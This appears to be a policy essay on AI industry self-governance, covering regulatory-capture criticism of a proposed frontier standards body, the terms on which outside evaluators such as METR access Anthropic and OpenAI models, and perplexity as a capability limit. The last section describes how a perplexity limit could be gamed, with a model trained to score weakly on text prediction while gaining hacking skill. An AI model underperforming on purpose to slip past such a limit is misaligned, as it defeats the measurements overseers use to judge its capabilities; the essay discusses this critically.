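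A common standard could protect the companies that write it from competition in several ways. The most familiar is through fixed costs. If certification costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. The tests could also favor the companies' own products, for example by assuming that a developer can monitor every user, which the maker of an open-weight model can't do. And the companies could set the threshold for a "frontier" model low enough to include smaller rivals' models.

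David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made this last charge against Anthropic after Amodei outlined possible legislation on 30 November. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many. A start-up that adapted an open model above that limit might then face all the rules. Sacks called this obvious regulatory capture, meaning that a regulated company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

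Sacks was criticising a bill, not SAFA, and in July he had said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. There is also a legitimate argument for a low limit, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. Hassabis's benchmarks avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do, though someone still has to choose them.

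Other critics distrust the arrangement whatever the threshold. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington acts.

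The best reply is that frontier developers know the most about the risks and would undergo most of the testing. Hassabis also proposed exempting start-ups and academics whose models fall below the benchmarks, and including representatives of open-source AI on the board. Varian's weakest-link case also gives the public a reason to want the rules to cover careless competitors, even if those competitors see the rules as a barrier.

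Leaving Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of tests would spare them an early burden, so it answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about control. If they also have no say while the three founders choose the benchmarks, they may later have to meet rules that others wrote. Some people in the industry had already raised this concern, according to 李, and the companies had not settled who could become a member. SAFA may be neutral among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but still favor them over other developers. Open membership and published reasons for each threshold would make the cartel charge much harder to sustain.

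The two main criticisms of SAFA could both be true. It could be lenient with the companies that pay for it, as critics say FINRA is, and still be expensive for outsiders to satisfy.

### The same evaluators on different terms

Companies can agree on a practice and still adopt different versions of it. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Altman backed the idea.

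Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received the access, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

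The terms affect what the public learns. If METR found the same weakness at both companies in the same week but agreed to OpenAI's request for a month's delay, readers would spend that month believing that only Anthropic had the problem, and Anthropic would look less safe for publishing sooner. Giving both companies the same maximum delay and the same rule on redactions would prevent this, and METR is well placed to ask for these terms because it works with both.

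There is no sign that the companies quarrelled over these terms. They may have different secrets to protect or different views of how much access is safe. Credit does seem to have helped the practice spread, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this happens. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

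This is rare direct evidence of a leader using credit deliberately, but it is Amodei's own account, and recruits have reason to flatter their new employer. The blogger thezvi warned in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if candidates praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, other companies may overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

If Amodei is right, credit can attract competitors to a practice, whereas in the worked example it drove the rival away. The outcomes differ because a competitor can copy a practice without using its author's name. OpenAI could admit evaluators under its own agreements and take credit for doing so. This makes copying attractive, but it also lets each company write its own terms, so this kind of race spreads practices more readily than it produces standards.

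Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners governments place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank examiners matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a release. For now the penalty is bad publicity, which makes the rules on redaction and delay more important than they would be for a bank.

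### Perplexity as a limit on AI

The disagreement over perplexity is more technical. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

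Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then:

Perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it takes little compute, works on any text, and has historically improved along with models' general ability.

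Two companies' perplexity figures may not be comparable if their models split text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats "standardise" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the second has a perplexity of only 4. Developers can fix this by using the same text and calculating the score per character, and a standards body should settle details like these.

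On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A developer that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make it a much better hacker, with little or no change in its perplexity score. Companies normally want benchmarks to make their models look strong, but under a limit they gain by looking weak, so a developer might train a model to predict ordinary text badly without losing its other skills.

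These objections are substantive, and researchers could test them by comparing models' perplexity with their scores on hacking or biology tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Kaplan also published figures on OpenAI's measure within four days, which is evidence against a simple refusal to follow a competitor. Commercial interests may still matter, since a limit on perplexity would constrain a company that relies on better text prediction more than one that relies on reinforcement learning. Either company could favour a measure for that reason, regardless of who proposed it.
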